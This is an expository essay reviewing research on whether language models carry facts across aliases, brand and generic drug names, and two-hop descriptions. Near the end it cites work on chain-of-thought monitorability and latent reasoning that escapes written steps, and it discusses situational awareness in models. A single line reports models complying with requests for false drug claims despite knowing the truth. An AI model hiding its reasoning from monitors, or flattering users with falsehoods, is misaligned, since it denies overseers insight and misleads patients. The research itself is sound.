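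They took their facts from Wikidata, a database in which each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and kept to 16 relations such as occupation. The finished dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names. Each pair sets the subject's standard name, which is the title of its Wikipedia article, against one other name. Only the name changes within a pair, so the right answer stays the same. The other names fall into three groups, which overlap a little:

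- 8,667 alternative names and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder;
- 4,928 spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy;
- 2,884 typical errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo.

People who write "Christian Ronaldo" mean the footballer, and a useful model should understand them. That is a reason to include such errors in a test of coreferential names, though one could object that "Christian Ronaldo" isn't one of his names.

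The researchers tested thirteen models: ten whose training text is public (from the Pythia, OLMo 2 and OpenSciRef families), the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 30B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. None is close to the strongest models of 2026. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name of the right answer, and a pair counted as consistent if the model was right under both names or wrong under both. If a model calls David Guetta an actor and his alias Jack Back a singer, the pair is consistent because both answers are wrong, even though they differ. The measure shows whether a new name changes the correctness of the answer, which is what a test of knowledge needs, but it understates how often a new name changes the answer itself.

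### Which changes of name matter

All thirteen models were inconsistent on some pairs. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent, though not always. Spelling variants caused the least inconsistency. For example, Pythia-12B correctly gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Alternative names and abbreviations caused the most inconsistency, and erroneous names mostly fell in between.

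Within the groups, initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard, while long versions of a name were easier, possibly because they often contain parts of the usual one. The pattern was much the same with reworded questions, so it doesn't depend on one phrasing.

For a sense of scale, the researchers' preliminary experiment is the most useful, because it gives the counts behind the percentages. It used Pythia-12B and 14,489 pairs that they made by adding redirects to an older set of questions, PopQA:

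| | Right under the standard name | Wrong under the standard name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was inconsistent on 23.7% of the pairs. This figure understates its inconsistency, because it was wrong both times in 6,775 of the consistent pairs. When the model was right under the standard name, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time.

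The 608 pairs in the top right are more surprising because the less standard name worked better. In RedirectQA, Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked what sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" for Pepillo II, another name for the same man. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model does not always recall a fact most reliably under the name Wikipedia prefers. This makes sense for a player whom most texts call by a nickname.

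Some of these successes may be luck, however. "Soccer" is a good guess for anyone with a Spanish nickname. The model answered "actor" for Jack Back and also for "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the name of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. It got his occupation right when the name was spelled correctly. "Actor" looks like its default for a person it doesn't recognise. When such a default happens to be true, a pair can be inconsistent even though the model knows nothing about the person under either name.

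### Mentions of the name and mentions of the person

There are two extreme views of how a model might store facts about someone with several names. On the first, it stores them separately for each name, so its answers about "Jack Back" depend only on texts that use that name. On the second, closure holds fully, so everything the model learns about the man under one name is available under all his names.

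Nishida and colleagues compared these views using the public training texts. They ran a program that links mentions in a text to Wikipedia entries, and counted how often each subject appeared under any name (the entity frequency) and under the exact name in the question (the name frequency). Accuracy rose with both counts. But the two counts also rise together, since people who are mentioned often tend to have frequent names, so the simple correlations don't show which view is right.

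The researchers therefore computed partial correlations. To find the partial correlation of entity frequency with accuracy, given name frequency, one first subtracts from both quantities whatever a straight-line fit on name frequency predicts, and then correlates what is left. (The frequencies are logarithms.) The two extreme views make opposite predictions:

- separate storage: ρ(entity, accuracy | name) = 0, because mentions under other names shouldn't help;
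- full closure: ρ(name, accuracy | entity) = 0, because only the total number of mentions should matter.

The results for two of the larger models show the general picture:

| Model | Name in the question | ρ(entity, accuracy \| name) | ρ(name, accuracy \| entity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Standard | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Other | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Standard | 0.113 | −0.032 |
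| OLMo 2 32B | Other | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The entity correlation was positive and statistically significant in all ten models, for both standard and other names. Texts about David Guetta therefore seem to help a little with questions about Jack Back, which wouldn't happen if the model stored each name's facts separately. The name correlation was close to zero or negative for standard names, as expected under full closure. For other names it was positive, and significant in eight of the ten models, so the frequency of the particular name in the training text still matters.

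The frequency evidence against separate storage is more robust than the frequency evidence against full closure. Among alternative names that appeared more than ten times, the entity correlation held in every model, but the name correlation remained significant only in the OLMo 2 family. The case against full closure doesn't depend on frequencies, though. Pythia-12B lost 2,821 correct answers when the name changed, which would not have happened if it knew under every name what it knew under one.

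All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. For Pythia, the analysis also covers just 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because it had to exclude every case in which either count was zero. Those cases include many of the rarest aliases.

Measurement error is another possible explanation. The linking program will have missed some mentions, which makes the name count noisy. The entity count could then improve the prediction by making up for that noise, even if the model stored facts separately under each name. I doubt this explains the whole effect, but nobody has ruled that out.

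Even when a model does link two names for a person, the link may not depend on a single record of that person. What the model learns to predict after "Stevie Wonder" may carry over to "Wonder" just because the names share a word. The extent of such links also matters to people who edit facts in a model, since an edit made under one name may not work under an alias.

### Do the models connect the names?

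Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions about whether two names belong to the same entity. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on pairs that match and pairs that don't) was 52.2%, while guessing gives 50%.

The model affirmed 38.6% of the true pairs for alternative names and abbreviations, 30.5% for spelling variants and 21.2% for errors. This is odd, because its factual answers were most consistent for spelling variants. Its answers also differed in consistency between initialisms and long names, but it affirmed those pairs at similar rates, 49.5% and 46.1%.

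One explanation is that a person can apply a fact learned under one name to another name without believing that the two names refer to the same thing. A reader who doesn't notice the missing full stops in "J M Coetzee" will use everything they know about Coetzee without thinking anything of the form "*a* is *b*". A network could do the same if it processes the two strings in nearly the same way. Another explanation is that Pythia-12B is bad at yes-or-no questions. Some of the false pairs were also hard, because changing one character of a name produces something very like a real misspelling.

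Another test is to look inside the models. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, fed five models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3 8B, sentences that mention people, places and teams, and recorded the vector each model computed at the last token of each mention. If a model recognizes "Obama" and "Barack Obama" as the same person, its vectors for the two names should lie close together and away from those for Joe Biden.

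The score combines the share of vectors in a cluster that belong to the right entity with the share of that entity's vectors that fall into the cluster. A score of 1 means the clusters match the entities exactly. For entities with several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 overall, far above baselines that used random vectors or fixed word vectors.

The score fell when the names had very little spelling in common, as with "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names the same Basque basketball team has used. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 in such cases. Its overall score rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8 and then declined. The input vectors reflect little more than the words themselves, so the model must connect the names mostly in its early layers, where it takes in the surrounding text.

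This is much better than the 52.2% on direct questions, but a sentence about Taugrés is likely to contain clues such as "basketball" or the name of an opponent, whereas "What is Jack Back's occupation?" contains almost none. Sakata and colleagues also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups. The result shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it to answer questions.

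### Three questions and eight patterns

For the Guetta case, the three questions that a tester needs to ask are whether David Guetta is a DJ, whether Jack Back is David Guetta, and whether Jack Back is a DJ. Each answer can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns:

| Guetta is a DJ | Jack Back is Guetta | Jack Back is a DJ | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | No failure |
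| right | right | wrong | Failure to combine known facts |
| right | wrong | wrong | Ignorance of the identity |
| right | wrong | right | Ignorance of the identity, with the fact known under both names |
| wrong | right | right | Failure to combine known facts |
| wrong | right | wrong | Ignorance of the fact |
| wrong | wrong | right | Ignorance of the identity |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Ignorance of both |

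Failure to combine appears twice because it can happen in either direction. A model may know that Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is Guetta but still call Jack Back an actor, or it may know that Jack Back is a DJ and that he is Guetta but call Guetta an actor. Only these two patterns violate the known-identity version of closure. A model that knows the fact under one name but doesn't know that both names refer to the same person is like Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

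A model can also get the fact right under both names without having learned that they refer to the same person, so consistent answers don't prove that it has connected them. It may have learned about Guetta's work from one set of texts and about Jack Back's from another, just as Lois could learn separately that Superman and Clark Kent both live in Metropolis.

RedirectQA provides all thirteen models' answers about the fact under each name. The answers about identity come only from Pythia-12B, and Nishida and colleagues compared them with the factual answers group by group, not pair by pair. Each number in the two-by-two table for Pythia-12B therefore combines the counts for two of the eight patterns. The 2,821 pairs in which only the standard name worked include both Lois-like ignorance and failures to combine, and the published data don't show how many there are of each. The same is true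 of the 608 pairs in which only the other name worked.

Matching the answers pair by pair would not help much with this model, because its "yes" answers are such weak evidence that it knows an identity. If a model knew no identities but said "yes" to a third of the identity questions at random, a third of its inconsistent pairs would look like failures to combine known facts.

The diagnosis works only if the model reliably accepts true identities and rejects false ones, and the tester asks each question in several ways. Asking about an invented name also helps. If the model also identifies "Jack Torvin" as a DJ, its correct answer about Jack Back is not evidence that it knows the alias.

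### Brand names and generic names

The better models do seem to know some pairs of names in medicine. Patients say "Advil" and "Tylenol" where textbooks say "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 multiple-choice questions from two medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA.

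The two kinds of name don't always refer to the same thing. A brand name refers to a product, and if that product is a cream, its name can't replace the substance's name in a sentence about injecting the substance. Some brand names belong to veterinary products, and others, such as "today" and "perform", are also ordinary words. Two physicians reviewed the questions and removed those in which swapping the names caused an error or an ambiguity, so the remaining questions should have the same right answer under either name.

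Of the 23 models, 21 did worse after the swap, with an average drop of about four percentage points. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. Gemini 1 Pro improved by four points. I would not rely on the scores of the models accessed through an API, because GPT-3.5 scored 97%, well above GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. The test dates from June 2024, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

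The researchers also asked the models to match brand names with generic names in multiple-choice questions, and the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. These models seem to know what the drug does and that both names refer to it, yet fail to combine these facts. That would be a failure of the known-identity version of closure.

The published figures don't quite establish this, because they are totals for each test and don't track individual drugs across both. The researchers made about two replacements per question, so if a model failed to match 3% of the pairs, up to 6% of the questions could contain a name from one of those pairs. That is enough to explain GPT-4o's loss of three points, but hardly Llama-3-70B's loss of seven. Multiple-choice matching is also easier than recalling the generic name unprompted, which a model has to do when "Advil" appears in the middle of a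 case.

Frequency probably contributes here, as it does in RedirectQA. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that memorisation causes the drop. Using overlaps of eight words or tokens, they found 99% of the MedQA test questions in Dolma, but only 34% of those from MedMCQA. If models had memorised the questions, a changed name might cause errors, but the drop was larger on MedMCQA, the less contaminated test. The researchers think the contamination explains this difference, presumably because a model that has memorised a question well can still recognise it with one word changed. But if memorisation reduces the effect of the swap, it is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

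They also tested a model trained only on Dolma, which lost nothing on MedQA. This tells us little, because the model scored 31% on four-option questions, only six points above chance, so its score could hardly fall. A comparison with fine-tuned models better supports their argument. Two versions of Llama-3-8B that ranked near the top of a medical leaderboard lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, while the original model lost seven. We would expect this if the extra training had fitted the two versions to the wording of the tests.

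More recent work on drug names suggests another cause. Many generic names end in a syllable that marks the drug's class, like "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models to choose a definition for each. The models often chose the one that fitted the ending, even though they could answer that no such drug exists. Some models also identified "tablecillin" as a medicine.

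To see how far the same habit lies behind answers about real drugs, Mo and colleagues replaced the ending, the stem or both with made-up syllables. They then measured the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct definition or, in a second task, to treating the drug as real. The share of the effect that comes from the ending alone is

affix score = (*p*(fake stem, real ending) − *p*(fake stem, fake ending)) / (*p*(real name) − *p*(fake stem, fake ending))

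averaged over ten fake versions of each drug. In the second task, OLMo-3-7B had a score of 0.21 for minocycline, so most of the effect depended on the whole name, and it described the drug correctly. For antazoline the score was 2.27, which means that the ending with a fake stem had more than twice the effect of the real name. The model attributed to antazoline the mechanisms of another drug, naphazoline.

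*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, reports that a model's answers were based mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 12–18% of drugs, depending on the task. For another 51–59%, the model showed little sign of knowing the particular drug. The rarer a drug was in the training text, the more the answers depended on the ending of its name.

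The result from Mo and colleagues bears on swaps between brand and generic names, though they did not test such swaps. Brand names mostly lack the endings that mark a drug's class, so replacing "ampicillin" with a brand name removes a clue as well as a familiar word. A model that answered correctly only because of "-cillin" did not know the fact about ampicillin, so its failure under the brand name is not a failure to carry knowledge from one name to the other. A better test of closure would ask about facts that the ending doesn't reveal, such as how minocycline differs from other drugs whose names end in "-cycline".

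*When helpfulness backfires* reuses Gallifant and colleagues' pairs of brand and generic drug names. It found that models comply with requests for false claims about drugs even when they have the knowledge to spot the error.

### Lois's ignorance and the ability to describe it

A model that fails on an alias resembles Lois Lane. Whether a model understands sentences about people like Lois is a separate question. A model that knows Clark Kent is Superman should answer that Clark Kent is strong, and also that Lois does not believe Clark Kent is strong. The model doesn't substitute one name for the other in the second answer, but this isn't a failure of closure, because the answer concerns Lois's knowledge rather than the model's.

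Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether GPT-2-XL (2019) and BERT-large (2018) encode when a description can replace a name without changing a sentence's meaning. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that they are the same person. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to distinguish equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones.

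The classifier was right every time on such short sentences, but it could succeed by spotting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the name in only one of them. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, no better than guessing. With GPT-2-XL, the classifier got 85.3% of the equivalent pairs right but only 15.5% of the others, so it labelled about 85% of pairs equivalent whether or not they were.

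This is the opposite of the mistake in RedirectQA. "What is Jack Back's occupation?" contains no verb of belief or desire, so the answer should be the same whichever name is used for the man, and the models failed because their answers depended on the name. In the sentences about wanting to meet Gagarin, the choice of expression should matter, but the classifier found no usable information about it in the vectors. A model could have either problem without the other. The experiment is too old and too indirect to show how a current model would answer a question about Lois.

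Wu and colleagues offer a reason why the two abilities might conflict in training. They trained small models from scratch on statements that two formulas in an artificial logical language have the same value. When each expression kept its value in every context, a classifier using the vectors of a GPT-2-style model was 98.8% accurate at telling whether two new formulas were equivalent. When the context could change an expression's value, accuracy fell to 79.9%. Statements of the form "*a* = *b*" are easier to learn from when *a* and *b* are interchangeable in every context, which is not the case in English.

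A network that treated "Clark Kent" and "Superman" as the same word would be bad at predicting text about what Lois believes or who is wearing glasses. Next-token training therefore puts some pressure on a model to represent the two names differently. Like readers of the comics, the model can do this and still give the same answer to "Is Clark Kent strong?" and "Is Superman strong?"

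## A name and a description of the same thing: questions that need two facts

A question can also replace a name with a description. "Where was the singer of 'Superstition' born?" has the same answer as "Where was Stevie Wonder born?", because Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition". If a model knows who sang the song and where Wonder was born, but can't say where the singer was born, it fails the known-identity version of closure under names and descriptions.

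Researchers call these two-hop questions because answering them takes two facts. What links the facts, here Stevie Wonder, is called the bridge entity. With aliases, it was hard to tell whether a model didn't know that two names referred to the same thing or knew the facts but failed to combine them. Two-hop experiments make this easier, since a tester can ask about each fact separately and keep only the cases in which the model gets both right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with naming the remaining failures the "compositionality gap".

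A model may correctly complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" just because many texts mention her alongside the song. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, therefore dropped every question that a model could still answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the word "performer" ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. A model that relies on such an association hasn't connected the description with the name, much like one that has learned the same fact separately under two aliases.

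### Two lookups in one pass

When a model has to answer immediately, it must find the bridge entity and recall the fact about it while computing a single token. The vector for each token passes through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer adds information from earlier tokens and from its own weights, and nothing passes back to earlier layers. So an earlier layer has to turn "the singer of 'Superstition'" into a representation of Stevie Wonder, and a later one has to use that to retrieve his birthplace.

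Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test whether the model identified the singer, they measured the score that the vector at the end of the description gave to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". The score was higher for "Superstition" than for another song, such as "Thriller", about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To test whether the model then recalled his mother, they strengthened the signal for Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer about 60% of the time.

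Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases. That is more than the 25% expected by chance, but it is about what we would see if the two effects were independent, since 70% of 60% is 42%. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the models use the identification to recall the mother. The results for particular kinds of question are better evidence, because up to 23% of the 52 kinds showed both effects in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the identification but hardly better at using it.

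Biran and colleagues worked out where in the network each step happens. They took a vector from one layer while a model read a two-hop question, and inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the vector represented. If the vector came from the word "Imagine" and the model began to write about John Lennon, the vector must already have carried information about Lennon at that layer. Across six models, this method recovered the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) from the end of the question's description of it in 41% to 78% of cases.

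On questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average. Information from the description reached the end of the prompt at about layer 10, and the final answer appeared there at about layer 13 or 14. We would expect this order if the model first identifies Lennon and then looks up his wife.

### When the identification comes too late

Suppose a model stores the fact that Lennon married Yoko Ono in layer 10, and a question describes Lennon without naming him. If the vector represents Lennon by layer 8, layer 10 can supply Ono. If it represents him only at layer 15, it has already passed layer 10, and the model fails unless some later layer also stores the marriage. The same model can answer correctly when the question names John Lennon, because it has the name from the start. A model can therefore have both facts in its weights and still be unable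 to combine them in one pass.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method called back-patching. They took questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, and reran the computation from there. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions, depending on the model and on which token's vector they moved. The method only ran the vector through some of the layers again, without changing the model's weights.

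The criterion for success was lenient, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs. Even so, luck alone would probably not produce so many correct names. But the experimenters had to know the answer to tell which pair had worked, so back-patching shows that the model could produce the answer without providing a way to get it when the answer is unknown.

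The timing data support the explanation less well. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Llama 3 8B had the largest difference for its size, averaging 11.9 for failures and 8.9 for successes.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested the effect of timing by giving a model the entity's representation at different layers. Shi recorded the vector the model produces for an entity when it reads the name in a neutral sentence ("This is about" followed by the name), then inserted that vector at the end of the description, one layer at a time. Inserting it in early layers (2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B) raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Putting the name itself in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion produced most of the same gain. Inserting the vector in late layers didn't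 help. Shi also found that when fine-tuning edits a fact, the vector at the description still mostly represents the old entity.

### Facts learned in separate documents

Lateness can't explain every failure. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing." They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The other 243 pairs were used for testing.

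The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. As with reversed facts, they didn't show even partial success. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right answer was no more likely than one drawn at random from the test set.

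If lateness were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to impose the right order by training only the early layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only later layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy on immediate answers stayed near zero.

They suspect the trouble arises because the model learns to use the name "Hay" in two different ways. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to predict after reading "Hay". An internal state that is good for producing a name may be no use for looking up another fact about that person. Wang and Sun similarly proposed, in the case of the reversal curse, that a network represents a person differently when it reads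 the name and when it is about to produce it.

In another experiment, only one of the two facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts linking invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact about the real thing, such as who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it immediately answered about 20% of the questions that combined them. If it needed both facts to answer correctly, it combined about three in ten of the pairs it could recall.

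No text on the web connects this invented woman with Odersky, so the model can't have memorised the answer. The 20% is therefore better evidence of substitution than a higher score on questions about celebrities would be. Balesni and colleagues leave open why a familiar bridge entity helps. Perhaps ordinary training text refers to Scala in so many ways that the later layers can use many different representations of it, whereas Hay appeared in only a few dozen similar sentences.

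Models also did better than chance when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document. That is weaker evidence that they combine facts, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to predict one directly from the other. The same problem arises with real facts. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found both two-step pathways and shortcuts straight from the question to the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024.

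### Immediate answers from recent models

More recent open models can often combine two known facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they rarely manage four. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of these models with reasoning switched off, on questions built from chains of up to six facts. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" needs two facts. They used a chain only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each fact in it. To rule out shortcuts, they also excluded chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities, or in which an earlier entity's name contained a later one's.

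The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-fact questions. These models knew every fact involved, so the remaining 36% to 63% are failures of the known-identity version of closure. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly.

When models had to recall four facts from their weights, their accuracy was 12% or less. If each additional fact carried the same risk of failure, the best model, with a 64% chance of success at each of the three links, would have scored 0.64³, or about 26%. We would expect this steeper fall if each lookup uses up layers and leaves fewer for the next. But long chains are harder in other ways too. Even with the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% with three facts to 81% with four.

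These scores will probably go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing down their steps if the base model, before any further training, has lower perplexity (it predicts text better). Some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that runs its vectors through the same layers more than once. Such a loop would do automatically what Biran and colleagues did by hand. If the model identified a bridge entity late in one pass, that information could still reach the layers that store facts about the entity on the next pass.

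### Knowledge that appears only after reasoning

Written reasoning removes both obstacles described above. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, the name "Hay" is part of the text and available from the first layer on, as it would be if the question had contained it. The fine-tuned models could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote this step first, but never without it. This result doesn't settle whether they already knew the answer before writing the step.

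There is a good case that a model that has to write out its reasoning to answer such a question already knew the answer. The reasoning adds no outside information, since everything the model writes comes from the question and its weights, and the step itself is trivial. Someone who takes a second to think "that's Stevie Wonder" before naming his birthplace would not say that they had just found out where the singer of "Superstition" was born.

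However, by the same argument, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would also know every theorem they could prove. People who can multiply can work out that 37 × 43 is 1,591 without help, but they may not know it until they do. Philosophers distinguish between believing something and being disposed to believe it once the question comes up. Before the reasoning, the fine-tuned models treated the right city as no more likely than a random one, so it is hard to say that they already believed the right answer, even in the thin sense of having a state that accounts for their answers across many prompts.

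It is probably most accurate to say that these models knew two facts and could work out a third. This is also why the comparison with the person who pauses is misleading. People can almost always take a second to think, so we rarely need to ask what they would know without it. A model that must answer in one token cannot work through the steps first, so it will answer as if it did not know.

How much the model has to write also matters, because writing "Stevie Wonder" is more like recalling a fact than doing a calculation, but writing a page of deductions is more like calculating. A tester could check how much the model needs by letting it write only the name of the bridge entity before it answers. If that is enough, the model was missing only the link between the description and the name. If it needs more, the reasoning may have been helping it recall one of the facts. *Thinking to Recall*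 found that reasoning often helps models recall the answers to simple factual questions, even when there are no facts to combine.

A model may not need a separate step to resolve some descriptions. "The first man on the Moon" occurs so often with "Neil Armstrong" that a model may process it almost as another name for him, whereas "the commander of Gemini 8", which also refers to Armstrong, probably requires the model to look up who commanded the mission. Both are descriptions by Kripke's test, since someone else could have walked on the Moon first or commanded Gemini 8. But a benchmark full of famous descriptions would overstate how well a model combines facts.

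### A model and its own name

In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), the philosopher John Perry argues that a belief about oneself is not the same as a belief about the person with one's name. He describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

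The explanation no longer works if we replace "I" with a name or a description. If we say that Perry stopped because he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess, we have to add that he believed himself to be John Perry, and "himself" reintroduces the "I". If Perry had amnesia, he could read that John Perry was making a mess and keep looking for him. This is a particular problem for the coarse-grained account of content, because "I am making a mess", said by Perry, is true in the same possible worlds as "John Perry is making a mess". Perry's answer was to distinguish what a person believes from the state in which they believe it. Perry and another shopper can both believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry believes it in the state that leads him to check his own cart.

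A language model could be in a similar position. Suppose its training documents describe an assistant called Marlow that always replies in German, but include none of Marlow's replies. The model might correctly state that Marlow replies in German but still reply in English when deployed as Marlow. To reply in German, it has to apply a fact about Marlow to its own output.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of a named assistant and found, to their surprise, that the models could then act as that assistant. They call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant information is in the weights and not in the prompt. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) treats the result as evidence about situational awareness, which it defines as having knowledge about oneself, drawing inferences about one's situation and acting on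 them.

The result shows that a model can act on a description without seeing an example of the behaviour, which is more than reciting the description. It is weaker evidence that the model has a belief about "me". If the prompt says that the next speaker is Marlow, German is the most likely continuation, as it would be for a German-speaking character in a novel. The model could therefore produce German without believing that it is Marlow.

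A harder test would leave the name out. The model would have to work out from its situation that it is Marlow, and then follow rules it had read only in the third person. If it failed, reminding it of the rules would not help, since it could already recite them. Perry, similarly, knew what the careless shopper with the sugar ought to do, but did not realize that he was that shopper.

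## An edited fact and what should follow from it

A model that gives the right birthplace both for Stevie Wonder and for the singer of "Superstition" may have combined two facts to get the second answer, or it may have learned the two answers separately. One way to find out is knowledge editing, in which researchers alter a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact, then check which other answers change. If the model's knowledge about something carries over to every name for it, an edit made under the name "Prince" should also affect answers about "Prince Roger Nelson", the musician's full name.

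### How an edit works

The editing literature writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Chrome, was developed by, Google). An edit replaces the object, for instance with "Apple". Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe a widely used family of methods known as locate-then-edit, which includes ROME and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. These methods treat a matrix W in one of the model's layers as a memory that turns a key, the vector k, into a value, the vector v:

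Wk = v

The key represents the subject, and the value represents what the model recalls about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "Chrome" after various opening words, and average the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. This gives k.
2. Search for a new value v* that makes "Apple" a likely continuation of "Chrome was developed by".
3. Add a matrix Δ to W such that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*.

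The simplest matrix that works is Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk). The real methods add terms that protect other facts, but the simple version is enough to show how an edit spreads. If another name has the key k′, the edit changes its value by

Δk′ = (v* − v) · (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

So the edit carries over to another name to the extent that the other name's key resembles the original's. The formula does not depend on what follows logically from the new fact.

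There is some reason to expect edits to reach aliases. Sakata and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B groups an entity's names best at around layer 8, and MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 8 of that model. There is less reason to expect edits to change the answers to reversed questions. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, a question about that sibling's family uses the sibling's key, which may have little in common with Prince's.

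### Prince's new sibling

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test what else changes after an edit. In their main example, the edit makes a certain Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. The benchmark has six criteria:

- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson should have the new sibling too.
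- Logical generalization: facts that follow by a rule about the relation should change. Being a sibling is symmetric, so Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the model should combine the new fact with what it knows about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the new fact should hold when a question describes the subject instead of naming it. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of its founder should include Carminowe.
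- Preservation: Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister, should still be his sibling.
- Relation specificity: other facts about Prince, such as who his mother is, should stay the same.

Subject aliasing corresponds to closure under coreferential names, and Compositionality II to closure under names and descriptions. Logical generalization mixes items that only restate the new fact, such as reversing "sibling", with items that combine it with a further fact through a rule, such as the rule that siblings have the same mother.

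Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects from Wikidata. They used the recent facts as true edits. For the other two sets, they made false edits by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. They scored only the edits that had worked, and only the questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

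The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six criteria. The exception was aliases, where they scored at least 86.8% in every setting. Scores for logical generalization varied a lot. With the model GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on random facts but 5.5% on facts about popular subjects. A fact about a popular subject has more facts that depend on it, which may make it harder to change consistently.

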